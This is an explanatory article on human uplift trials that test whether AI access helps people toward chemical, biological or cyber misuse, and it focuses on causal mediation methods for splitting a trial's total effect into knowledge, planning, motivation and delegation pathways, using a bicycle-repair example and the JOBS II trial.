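# How AI assistance could help misuse: separating knowledge, planning and motivation in human uplift studies

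## What uplift trials measure and what they leave open

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can achieve. Researchers give the system to one group of participants but not another, set both groups the same task and compare the results. This method, the randomized controlled trial, is familiar from medicine and economics, and researchers have also used it to study AI in ordinary work such as programming, legal services and customer support. In AI safety, they use it to find out whether a model would help someone do serious harm, usually with a biological or chemical weapon or through a cyberattack, beyond what that person could have managed without it.

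Most of these trials produce a single figure, the total effect, which is the difference in outcome that AI access causes. An assistant might tell people something they did not know, help them work out the next step, keep them at the task or do the work for them. The total effect could be the same in all four cases.

### The two-group trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI assistant helps beginners fix slipping bicycle gears. They recruit 200 beginners and randomly assign each to work with or without the assistant. The same person can't attempt a first repair both ways, so the researchers use the group without the assistant to estimate how the other group would have done without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in mechanical skill, patience and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups' results differ by more than chance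 would produce, the assistant is the likely cause.

In misuse research the second group is usually an internet-only control, whose members may search the web but may not use AI models. An attacker without AI would still have a search engine, so a comparison with people who had nothing would attribute to the model whatever a search could have supplied. To keep the control group from using AI in the eight-week laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the researchers issued laptops and phones and used firewalls to block every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. Control participants could read discussion forums but could not post in them, since a reply would count as outside help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns of two problems that are harder to prevent.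 Participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, and AI now generates some of the web pages they read. If AI helps with the task, both problems reduce the measured effect.

An uplift trial might measure whether participants finish a repair, how experts mark a written plan, or how long a task takes. Trials about weapons nearly always use an indirect measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that studying AI help with real weapons could breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often use harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. The interviewees pointed out that real attackers cannot be recruited and that the students or professionals who replace them have different motives.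 The 16 studies discussed in the interviews ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

If 40 of the 100 people with the internet alone fix the gears, and 60 of the 100 with the assistant do, the total effect is 20 percentage points as a difference and 1.5 as a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, favour the ratio, which they write as

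U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H the performance of people without it. The ratio has no unit, so researchers can set trials with quite different scoring side by side. It also hides the starting point. Three successes in a hundred against two gives the same 1.5, though only one more person has succeeded. Where nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a flag for a wholly new capability. In a small trial, though, a control group with no successes may just be bad luck.

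Both figures normally count everyone in the AI group, including people who barely used the assistant. They therefore measure the effect of giving people access, which can differ from the effect on those who use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the two effects separately.

### Why developers and governments run them

Benchmarks and red-teaming test a model without studying how people would use its output. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures how well the model answers. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model, and Vaccaro and colleagues object that the exercise usually stops once the output appears. It doesn't show whether anyone could have acted on that output or found the same thing with a search engine.

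Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, included human uplift evaluations in its first published account of its methods because it wanted to estimate what models add to bad actors' capabilities beyond existing tools such as internet search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists uplift studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security and pairs them with thresholds for unacceptable risk.

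Companies have written such thresholds into their policies, including OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the framework's test for biology and chemistry, which is whether a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what the novice could do without the model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach that level and was particularly worried about "novice uplift". A developer with such a threshold needs some evidence about people as well as models.

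### A disputed word

Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the AI Safety Institute ties the word to bad actors and harmful tasks, the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave every participant AI in the pilot it describes in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). There, "uplift" meant how much faster people worked with a newer model than with an older one. The speedup was about 1.8 times.

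Even within weapons research, "uplift" has different meanings. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define "material uplift" as a gain over public tools that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They measure it in written plans, estimating help with creating a plan separately from help with improving one. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reserve "real uplift" for cases where a beginner becomes able to carry out a complex technical task in practice. A model could therefore provide material uplift without providing real uplift.

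Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold refers to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites an Anthropic control condition of "2023 level online resources". Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model with similar open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. As free models improve, a new model adds less to what is already available, even as its advantage over the tools of 2021 grows. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

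The word "uplift" is also open to objection because it presupposes that performance goes up. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer for this reason, but keep it because the field has settled on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would replace it with "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. The objection is fair. The AI Safety Institute noted in 2024 that language models were often wrong and might leave a novice worse off. "Uplift" is a workable term if it means the change in what people achieve with AI compared with a stated alternative, and if that change can be zero or negative.

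### Four routes from access to outcome

A pathway is a route by which AI access changes the outcome. The bicycle serves for all four.

In the knowledge pathway, the assistant helps by supplying facts or explanations that the person lacked. For example, a beginner can struggle to remove a bicycle's left pedal until the assistant tells them that it unscrews clockwise. In a trial where the control group has only the internet, the missing fact is often already online, so the assistant may instead help people find it sooner or understand it better.

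On the planning pathway, the assistant helps the person choose and order the steps and work out why something failed. Suppose a rider fits a new bicycle chain and it slips. The manual covers every possible cause, but the rider cannot tell which one applies. The assistant asks whether the chain slips on all the sprockets or only on the ones the rider uses most. If it slips only on those, they are probably worn.

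The motivation pathway consists of confidence, effort, persistence and the willingness to start. For example, a rider who would have taken the bicycle to a shop tries the repair at home because the assistant makes it look manageable, or goes back to it after two failures.

Unlike all of these, delegation need not change the person at all. For example, someone building a wheel has to do a small calculation to order spokes of the right length. If an assistant does it for them, the spokes fit, but the builder knows no more geometry than before.

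This is a working division rather than an established taxonomy, though the literature supports parts of it. In tests of 2023 models, the AI Safety Institute found that web search and language models often gave users broadly the same level of information. It attributed the models' potential advantage largely to coaching and troubleshooting. This distinction between information and coaching is close to the one between knowledge and planning. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave business consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their training. The consultants scored higher than a control group, but afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions, so their improvement evidently did not depend on lasting knowledge. It was not pure delegation either, because the researchers had picked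 tasks that ChatGPT could not solve alone. To detect delegation, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI system attempts the task alone. If it does as well as people do with its help, the people may only be passing on its output.

The pathways overlap. Good information can raise confidence, and a confident person asks more questions and learns more. Troubleshooting advice usually includes facts. Expectations complicate this further, because participants know whether they have an AI system and may try harder if they believe it will help. Paskov and colleagues write that researchers can treat such expectancy effects as a distortion to remove or as part of how people really use AI. Researchers studying motivation have reason to take the second view.

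### Knowing a procedure and being able to perform it

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing or watching. A manual can explain how to straighten a buckled wheel by tightening and loosening spokes, but a person who can recite the manual may still ruin the wheel, because it takes practice to know how far to turn each spoke and when to stop.

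Writers on biosecurity distinguish describing laboratory work from doing it because the work depends so heavily on practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill is often the main barrier in biology for an untrained person, and that describing a design is much easier than executing it. A trial that grades written plans could therefore show that AI helps a lot with planning, even though planning was not the hardest part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also treats limited tacit knowledge as a significant barrier for non-experts, though it reports a contrary analysis in which the barrier is judged to be overstated.

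Part of that disagreement is about how much practical skill can be taught in words. If an assistant can interpret a beginner's description of what went wrong and suggest a correction, it may replace some of what an experienced colleague would have taught at the bench. That help would come mainly through the planning pathway. So even if studies show that facts alone don't make someone a competent experimenter, they don't yet show that AI assistance can't.

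### Mediators and moderators

A mediator is a variable that AI access changes and that in turn changes the outcome. In the bicycle trial, what a participant has learned about gears after half an hour with the assistant may be a mediator. A moderator is a characteristic present before the trial that makes the effect of AI access larger or smaller. Whether the participant had ever repaired a bicycle may be one.

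The same trait can be a moderator or a mediator, depending on when researchers measure it. Confidence measured before random assignment can only be a moderator, because the assistant cannot have affected it yet, but confidence measured an hour into the task could be a mediator. The same is true of skill with AI tools. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in a complete newcomer to generative AI, but possibly a good deal in the same person six months later.

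Biosecurity writers discuss prior expertise more than any other moderator of uplift. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, non-experts may gain easier access to information, while specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Such a difference can suggest a pathway but doesn't establish one. Novices might gain more than experts because they lacked facts, or because they would otherwise have given up sooner. These differences are also hard to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives an example in which a trial is large enough to find a moderate overall effect but has only a 10 per cent chance of finding a plausible difference in uplift between novices and experts.

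### One total effect, several explanations

The 20 extra people in a hundred who fixed their gears may have learned a fact, got past a fault that the others couldn't, or kept trying for longer. We can't tell from the number of repaired bicycles which of these explanations applies, or whether several do.

When a model helps people with a dangerous task, the reason it helps affects which measures to reduce the risk are worth trying. If the model's facts made the difference, a developer might filter them out of the training data. Filtering would do much less if the model helped people diagnose their failures, and limits on extended troubleshooting would then be more relevant. If the model helped by encouraging people, it might still do so under both measures. If people delegated work to the model, the developer would need to limit what the system itself will carry out.

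A total effect near zero is also hard to interpret. The assistant may have done nothing, or it may have helped in one way and hindered in another, for example by giving both useful explanations and confident mistakes. In the laboratory trial with the firewalled laptops, access to language models did not give novices the expected advantage. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the result was not only due to novices lacking tacit knowledge that text could not teach. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A lack of manual skill might still limit novices using later models, but bad advice would limit them less as the advice improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model did give better advice.

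## How a total effect is split into pathways

Researchers can try to explain a trial's result by reading transcripts, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, or by using a statistical method called causal mediation analysis. In a mediation analysis, they measure a suspected mediator, such as what participants have learned, and estimate how much of the total effect runs through it (the indirect effect) and how much does not (the direct effect). The arithmetic is fairly simple, but the estimates depend on an assumption that random assignment doesn't guarantee and that researchers can't check from the trial's own data.

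### Regression and the product of coefficients

Many social scientists learned mediation analysis from *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986). By 2010 the article had more than 17,000 citations, according to *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010).

Suppose everyone in the bicycle trial takes a short quiz about gears half an hour in, before finishing the repair. The totals are still 40 repairs with the internet alone and 60 with the assistant.

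| Group | Quiz | People | Fixed the gears | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | Passed | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Internet alone | Failed | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Assistant | Passed | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Assistant | Failed | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |

Baron and Kenny's approach uses three regression equations:

M = i₁ + aT + e₁

Y = i₂ + cT + e₂

Y = i₃ + c′T + bM + e₃

T is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for the others. M is the mediator, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and Y is the outcome, 1 for working gears and 0 otherwise. Each i is a constant, and each e stands for everything else that makes one person's result differ from another's. Researchers estimate the other four quantities. The effect of access on the mediator is a, and the total effect of access on the outcome is c. The coefficient b is the difference in outcome between people who have the same access but differ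 by one unit on the mediator, and c′ is the effect of access that remains once the equation includes the mediator.

Here a is 0.20, because 20 more people in a hundred passed the quiz with the assistant. In both groups, those who passed were 37.5 percentage points more likely to fix the gears, so b is 0.375. The product ab, 0.075, is the estimated indirect effect. It implies that 7.5 of the 20 extra repairs in a hundred came through knowledge, which leaves 12.5 for the direct effect c′. In linear equations like these the two parts always add up to the total:

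c = c′ + ab

Baron and Kenny required that access affect the mediator, that access affect the outcome, and that the mediator affect the outcome when access is in the equation too. If all three hold in the predicted direction, c′ will be smaller than c, and if c′ is zero they speak of perfect mediation. They also give a standard error for the product,

√(b²sₐ² + a²s_b² + sₐ²s_b²),

where sₐ and s_b are the standard errors of a and b. For the bicycle trial it comes to about 3 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from roughly 2 to 13 points. That is a wide range for a trial of 200 people, though it excludes zero.

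Baron and Kenny warned of errors from poor measurement of the mediator and from reverse causation. A five-minute quiz measures knowledge of gears only roughly, and when the coefficients are positive, this error makes the indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large. Reverse causation is a risk if researchers measure confidence after the repair, because success may have made people confident.

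### Defining the effects without a regression

The regression approach defines an indirect effect as the product of two coefficients, so it's unclear what the product estimates, especially when the relationships aren't linear. Epidemiologists and computer scientists later supplied definitions that don't depend on any statistical model, first in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and then in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001).

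The definitions use potential outcomes, which are the results a person would get under different conditions, including conditions that never occur. Write M(1) for what a given person would know with the assistant and M(0) for what the same person would know without it. Write Y(t, m) for that person's result if access were t (1 or 0) and knowledge were m. E means the average over everyone. Then:

Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

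Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

The natural direct effect is the gain from having the assistant if each person knew only what they would have known without it. The natural indirect effect is the gain from having the extra knowledge the assistant would have given each person, but not the assistant itself. The controlled direct effect is the gain from having the assistant if everyone had the same knowledge, m.

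Pearl illustrates the difference between "natural" and "controlled" with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect holds aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug. That amount is zero, so the drug has no natural direct effect on this patient. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor fixes the aspirin at a suitable dose. If the drug causes headaches that patients treat with aspirin, a manufacturer that wants to remove the headaches needs to know the natural direct effect, which is how well the drug would still work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. A developer faces much the same question when it wonders how much an assistant would still help if it stopped teaching people facts.

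In a second version of the natural indirect effect, the person keeps the assistant while their knowledge changes: E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]. The total effect always equals the natural direct effect plus this second version. The two versions are equal if the extra knowledge changes the outcome by the same amount with the assistant as without it.

All of the natural effects involve a combination that nobody observes, such as Y(1, M(0)), the result a person would get with the assistant if they knew only what they would have known without it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that some statisticians are uncomfortable drawing conclusions about such a quantity. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, where every participant experiences both conditions, cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions.

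The definitions don't specify what counts as a mediator, so researchers have to choose. Imai and colleagues give the example of a live flu vaccine. A virologist would probably study antibodies as the mediator between vaccination and flu, while a social scientist might study the consent form, since parents who read about the risks may skip the child's second dose. Both choices are valid. Researchers likewise choose the categories "knowledge", "planning" and "motivation" in an uplift trial, and they must decide how to measure each one before they can estimate its share of the total effect.

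The definitions also assume that a given level of the mediator has the same effect however a person reached it. That may be false for knowledge, because a fact that an assistant supplies just as a repair goes wrong could help more than the same fact in a handout, even if both produce the same quiz score.

Researchers are still working on the definitions. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) reviews effects defined by removing an exposure from the population as it is. People who never smoked, for instance, contribute nothing to the estimated effect of eliminating smoking. An uplift trial instead compares everyone having AI access with nobody having it, although outside the trial some people already use AI and others never will.

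People who never smoked contribute nothing to an estimate of what would happen if smoking disappeared. An uplift trial instead compares everyone having AI access with nobody having it, although outside the trial some people already use AI and others never will.

### Why randomizing access is not enough

To estimate natural effects from a trial, researchers have to assume something about who ends up with which level of the mediator. Imai and colleagues call their version sequential ignorability. It has two parts:

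{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people who share". X stands for the traits researchers measured before assignment, such as age or earlier experience, and x for their particular values. Both t and t′ can be 0 or 1. The first line means that among people with the same measured traits, who gets the assistant is unrelated to how they would do or what they would learn. Random assignment ensures this. The second line means that among people with the same access and the same measured traits, the level of the mediator each person reaches is also as good as random. Each level must also be possible in both groups.

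Random assignment doesn't help researchers estimate the second line, because they decide who gets the assistant but not who passes the quiz. Passing depends partly on what each person is like.

The bicycle results show how this can go wrong. Suppose half the people in each group are diligent, and nobody has measured diligence. With the internet alone, 35 of the 50 diligent people and 5 of the other 50 pass the quiz. With the assistant, 45 and 15 pass. In each case, the number who fix their gears is the same as the number who pass. Suppose too that quiz knowledge doesn't help with the repair, so a diligent person who passed is no more likely to succeed than a diligent person who failed.

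These assumptions produce exactly the table above. In the internet-only group, 35 of the 40 people who passed are diligent, but only 15 of the 60 who failed are. Comparing those who passed with those who failed therefore mostly compares diligent people with everyone else. The regression treats the difference as an effect of knowledge and multiplies it by the assistant's real effect on quiz scores. This gives an indirect effect of 7.5 points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, although the true indirect effect is zero. The total effect of 20 points is still correct, because diligence is balanced between the two access groups.

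If the researchers had measured diligence beforehand and compared diligent people only with one another, the false pathway would have disappeared. But they would also have to account for patience, mechanical aptitude, free time and anything else that affects both learning and repairs. Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* says that users of the traditional approach often ignore this requirement, and that it can go unmet in randomized trials as well as observational studies.

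### A worked example: the JOBS II trial

*A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) demonstrates its methods on data from JOBS II, a randomized field experiment on a training programme for unemployed people. After a screening questionnaire, the trial's researchers randomly assigned 1,801 unemployed workers to a treatment or control group. The treatment group attended workshops on searching for a job and coping with setbacks. The control group received a booklet of job-search tips, much as an internet-only control group in an uplift study has a search engine.

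The original researchers thought the workshops would improve mental health by raising job-search self-efficacy, people's confidence that they could look for work effectively. They measured self-efficacy after the workshops and depressive symptoms later, both on scales from one to five. Imai and colleagues also adjusted for pre-trial depression, education, income, economic hardship and several other traits.

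| Effect of the workshops | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| On self-efficacy | +0.100 | 0.018 to 0.182 |
| On depression, through self-efficacy | −0.016 | −0.030 to −0.002 |
| On depression, directly | −0.032 | −0.107 to 0.046 |
| On depression, in total | −0.047 | −0.120 to 0.023 |

The workshops raised self-efficacy by a tenth of a point. Dividing the indirect effect by that figure implies that each extra point of self-efficacy was associated with about 0.16 points less depression. The indirect effect is about a third of the estimated total, but that share is uncertain because the interval for the total includes zero. All the effects are small on a five-point scale.

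Imai and colleagues then stopped assuming a straight-line relationship between self-efficacy and depression. Depression began to fall only once self-efficacy passed about the middle of its scale, and the estimated indirect effect grew slightly, to −0.022. If confidence worked the same way in an uplift trial, a model that encouraged very hesitant people might not change what they achieved.

None of this removes the doubt about traits like diligence. Critics of the JOBS II analysis have pointed out that people whose sense of mastery rose by a point in the workshops may differ from people who had the same rise without them.

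### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers can't test the second part of sequential ignorability, but they can work out how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion. Imai and colleagues do this with ρ (rho), the correlation between e₁ and e₃, which are the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome in the regression equations. Under sequential ignorability, ρ is zero. It is positive if an unmeasured trait raises both the mediator and the outcome, and negative if the trait raises one and lowers the other.

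Imai and colleagues prove that, without the assumption, any value of ρ between −1 and 1 fits the trial data equally well, and the indirect effect could be of any size. So the researcher tries a range of values, recalculates the indirect effect for each, and reports the value of ρ at which the indirect effect reaches zero. In the bicycle trial that value is 0.375, which is also the correlation that diligence produced.

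A correlation between two error terms is hard to picture, so Imai and colleagues also express it as

ρ² = R²_M × R²_Y,

where R²_M is the share of the unexplained variation in the mediator for which the hidden trait accounts, and R²_Y the equivalent share for the outcome. Diligence accounted for 37.5 per cent of each.

Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report seemed to make students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about order. That conclusion would hold unless ρ were below −0.68. The most obvious hidden trait was political ideology, and they thought conservatism would probably increase both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan. If so, ideology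 would make ρ positive and could not have created the result.

The JOBS II result is much more fragile. Imai, Keele and Tingley report that the indirect effect reaches zero at a ρ of −0.165 for people in the workshops and −0.245 for people in the control group. The confidence intervals already include zero at −0.06 and −0.09. By the formula above, the workshop group's estimate would become statistically insignificant if a hidden trait accounted for only about 6 per cent of the unexplained variation in each of self-efficacy and depression. Emotional resilience is a plausible example, since it could make people both more confident and less depressed, though the adjustment for earlier depression should already have captured some of it.

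There is no agreed value of ρ at which a result counts as robust, but a mediation estimate from an uplift trial is much easier to judge if the researchers report how strongly a trait such as diligence would have to influence the results to explain it away.

### Pathways that cancel

The total effect is the sum of the effects along each pathway, so it can be zero when those effects cancel out. Pearl repeats a classic example about a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so the pill might cause clots directly and prevent them indirectly. Its total effect would depend on how many of the women taking it would otherwise have become pregnant.

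Baron and Kenny's conditions, if followed strictly, require a total effect before the search for a mediator can continue. According to course notes from Portland State University, this procedure may miss mediation when the indirect and direct effects have opposite signs. Imai and colleagues consider the test of the total effect unnecessary. In JOBS II, where the total effect was not statistically significant, the test would have ended the analysis before anyone looked at self-efficacy.

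Indirect effects can also cancel each other out. *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness*, a survey study of design innovation competence, reports one indirect association of 0.093 and another of −0.088. Their sum is 0.0045, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study did not use random assignment, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence of causation.

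A null result in an uplift trial could occur because the effects of two pathways cancel out, but a null result alone is not evidence of this. To show cancellation, researchers would have to measure both pathways and find an effect in each.

### Mediators that affect one another

Pathways can overlap, because part of an effect can run through one mediator and then another. Suppose that, of the 20 extra repairs, 4 come through confidence alone, 5 through knowledge alone, 3 through confidence that led to knowledge, and 8 through neither. Counting the 3 under knowledge gives knowledge 8 repairs and confidence 4, while counting them under confidence gives knowledge 5 and confidence 7. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* treats both allocations as legitimate, so a statement such as "40 per cent of the uplift was knowledge" means little unless the researchers explain which one they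 chose.

Analysing each mediator separately and adding the results would give 15 repairs, but only 12 came through either mediator. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* found this double counting in simulations where one mediator caused another. Estimating the mediators jointly avoided it.

In real trials, the estimated shares can be unstable. *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction* analyses a large trial of a weight-loss and diabetes drug that reduces heart attacks and strokes. Body weight and waist circumference together accounted for an estimated 12.3 per cent of the benefit, less than either did separately. A group of other risk factors accounted for an estimated 46.0 per cent, but adding weight and waist to that group lowered the estimate to 31.4 per cent, with a confidence interval from −30.1 to 143.6 per cent.

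Linked mediators also undermine sequential ignorability. If the assistant raises confidence, and confidence affects both learning and repairs, then confidence distorts the estimate for knowledge just as diligence did. Researchers could measure diligence and adjust for it because it existed before the trial, but this isn't enough for confidence, which is partly a result of access. Imai and colleagues explain that adjusting for such a variable identifies the natural effects only with a further assumption, for instance that the direct effect of access is the same at every level of the mediator. Their sensitivity analysis doesn't cover this case.

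### When access and mediator interact

Access and a mediator interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the assistant diagnoses faults well, but its diagnoses help only people who persist with the bicycle after a first failure. Among people who give up, 30 per cent have working gears, with or without the assistant. Among people who persist, 50 per cent succeed without it and 70 per cent with it. The assistant also raises the number who persist from 50 in a hundred to 75. The totals are again 40 repairs without the assistant and 60 with it.

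The assistant has no single direct effect here. It would add nothing if everyone gave up and 20 points if everyone persisted. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total would therefore give an "indirect effect" of 20 points in the first case and zero in the second. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* cautions that this subtraction has no meaningful causal interpretation when there is an interaction.

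VanderWeele (2015), in *A Unification of Mediation and Interaction*, divides the total into four parts instead. For a mediator with two values, let I stand for the interaction, Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0), which is 20 points in this example. If no hidden trait affects both persistence and success, the averages are:

| Part | Formula | Extra repairs per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect: neither mediation nor interaction | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 0 |
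| Reference interaction: interaction only | I × M(0) | 10 |
| Mediated interaction: both | I × [M(1) − M(0)] | 5 |
| Pure indirect effect: mediation only | [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] × [M(1) − M(0)] | 5 |

The 10 repairs in the second row come from people who would have persisted anyway but needed the assistant's diagnosis to succeed. The assistant also persuaded other people to persist. Their persistence alone would have produced 5 more repairs, and another 5 required both persistence and the diagnosis.

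The first two parts add up to the natural direct effect and the last two to a natural indirect effect, as *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* explains. Each sum is 10 points here. The natural indirect effect has two versions, 10 points if people keep the assistant and 5 if they don't, and the mediated interaction is the difference between them. A researcher could therefore correctly report that motivation accounted for half of the uplift or a quarter of it, depending on which version they use.

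Robins and Greenland found that an interaction of this kind prevents researchers from separating direct and indirect effects, even if they randomize both the exposure and an intervention that blocks the mediator. Such a trial can still show how much of the exposure's harm would disappear if someone controlled the mediator. In the bicycle example, all of the harm would disappear even though half of the assistant's effect counts as direct, because the assistant adds nothing when nobody persists.

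## Trial designs that can test a pathway

If a trial randomizes only access to AI, researchers must assume that no unmeasured factor, such as diligence, affects both the mediator and the outcome. They can rely less on that assumption if they also intervene on the mediator. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) compares several ways to do this. Each requires its own assumption, and much depends on whether researchers can change the mediator without changing anything else.

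### Measuring the mediator in an ordinary trial

In what Imai and colleagues call the single-experiment design, researchers randomize access, measure the mediator and then measure the outcome, as in the bicycle trial with its quiz. Imai and colleagues show that if researchers assume nothing beyond random assignment, and the mediator and the outcome each have two values, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero. The trial therefore can't show whether the pathway helped or hurt. In the bicycle trial, 60 per cent of people succeed with the assistant. If they had used the assistant but had only the knowledge they would have had without it, anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of people could have succeeded. The indirect effect could therefore be anything from −40 points (60 minus 100) to +60 points (60 minus 0). The regression narrowed this range to a single estimate of 7.5 points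 only by adding the assumption about hidden traits.

An experiment by Brader and colleagues (2008), which Imai and colleagues discuss, has the same weakness. Participants read a news story about immigration. The researchers randomly varied the story's tone and whether its picture showed a Latino or a white man. Participants then reported how anxious they felt and whether immigration should increase or decrease. Those who saw the Latino man with a negative story were the most anxious and the most opposed to immigration. The experiment can't show that anxiety caused the opposition, because the researchers didn't randomize anxiety, and people who worry easily may also differ in their politics. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, object that relying on measured beliefs in this way "breaks" the experiment, because it brings back the nonrandomized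 data that the experiment was meant to avoid.

Some researchers add a second trial. They show in one trial that access raises knowledge and in the other that teaching people raises their success, then infer that access works through knowledge. Imai and colleagues point out that this "causal chain" can get the sign of the indirect effect wrong if people respond differently. Suppose 40 people in a hundred learn about gears only if they have the assistant, and a little knowledge harms them because they take apart a mechanism they can't put back together. The other 60 learn the same amount with or without the assistant, and knowledge turns their failure into success. The first trial finds that the assistant teaches 40 more people in a hundred. The second finds that teaching everyone adds 20 repairs, the 60 gained minus the 40 lost. Both results are positive, but the assistant teaches only the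 people whom knowledge harms, so its indirect effect is a loss of 40 repairs.

### The parallel design

In the parallel design, researchers randomly divide participants between two experiments. They randomize only access to the assistant in the first, and both access and the mediator in the second. In the bicycle example, the second experiment would have four groups, because researchers would either teach people about gears or keep them from learning about them, with and without the assistant.

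The second experiment can show whether the link between quiz passes and repairs came from knowledge or from diligence, because the two explanations predict different success rates.

| Explanation | Internet, not taught | Internet, taught | Assistant, not taught | Assistant, taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge helps | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Diligence explains it | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

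Researchers take the total effect from the first experiment and subtract the direct effect that they find in the second. Writing D = 0 for the first experiment and D = 1 for the second, the indirect effect is

A parallel design randomly assigns participants to one of two experiments. The first (D=0) randomizes only AI access (T), while the second (D=1) randomizes both AI access and the mediator (M), such as whether participants are given a piece of knowledge. If the direct effect of AI access on each participant's outcome (Y) does not depend on the mediator, the average effect that passes through the mediator is the total effect in the first experiment minus the weighted average of the direct effects in the second: [E(Y | T=1, D=0) − E(Y | T=0, D=0)] − Σₘ [E(Y | T=1, M=m, D=1) − E(Y | T=0, M=m, D=1)] × Pr(M=m | D=1).

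The sum is the average gain from the assistant across the levels of the mediator. If knowledge helps, that gain is 12.5 points, and the indirect effect is 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 points. If diligence explains the results, the gain is 20 points and the indirect effect is zero.

The subtraction depends on two assumptions. One is consistency, which means that a person gets the same result at a given level of the mediator whether they reached it themselves or the researchers put them there. Imai and colleagues write that without consistency the second experiment provides no information about mechanisms. A lesson on gears could easily violate consistency by encouraging people as well as informing them. Keeping people ignorant without violating it is harder still, because they have to use an assistant that won't explain gears, which may frustrate them.

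The other assumption is that access and the mediator don't interact for any individual. Imai and colleagues construct a population of two equally common types in which the interactions cancel on average. The formula gives an indirect effect of zero, although the true value is 1, the largest possible. Researchers can test whether the interaction is zero on average, but not whether it is zero for each person. They can make the assumption more plausible by measuring traits that might affect the interaction and running the design separately among people with similar traits. Without the assumption, the parallel design yields only a range of possible values, but unlike the single experiment, it can sometimes show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

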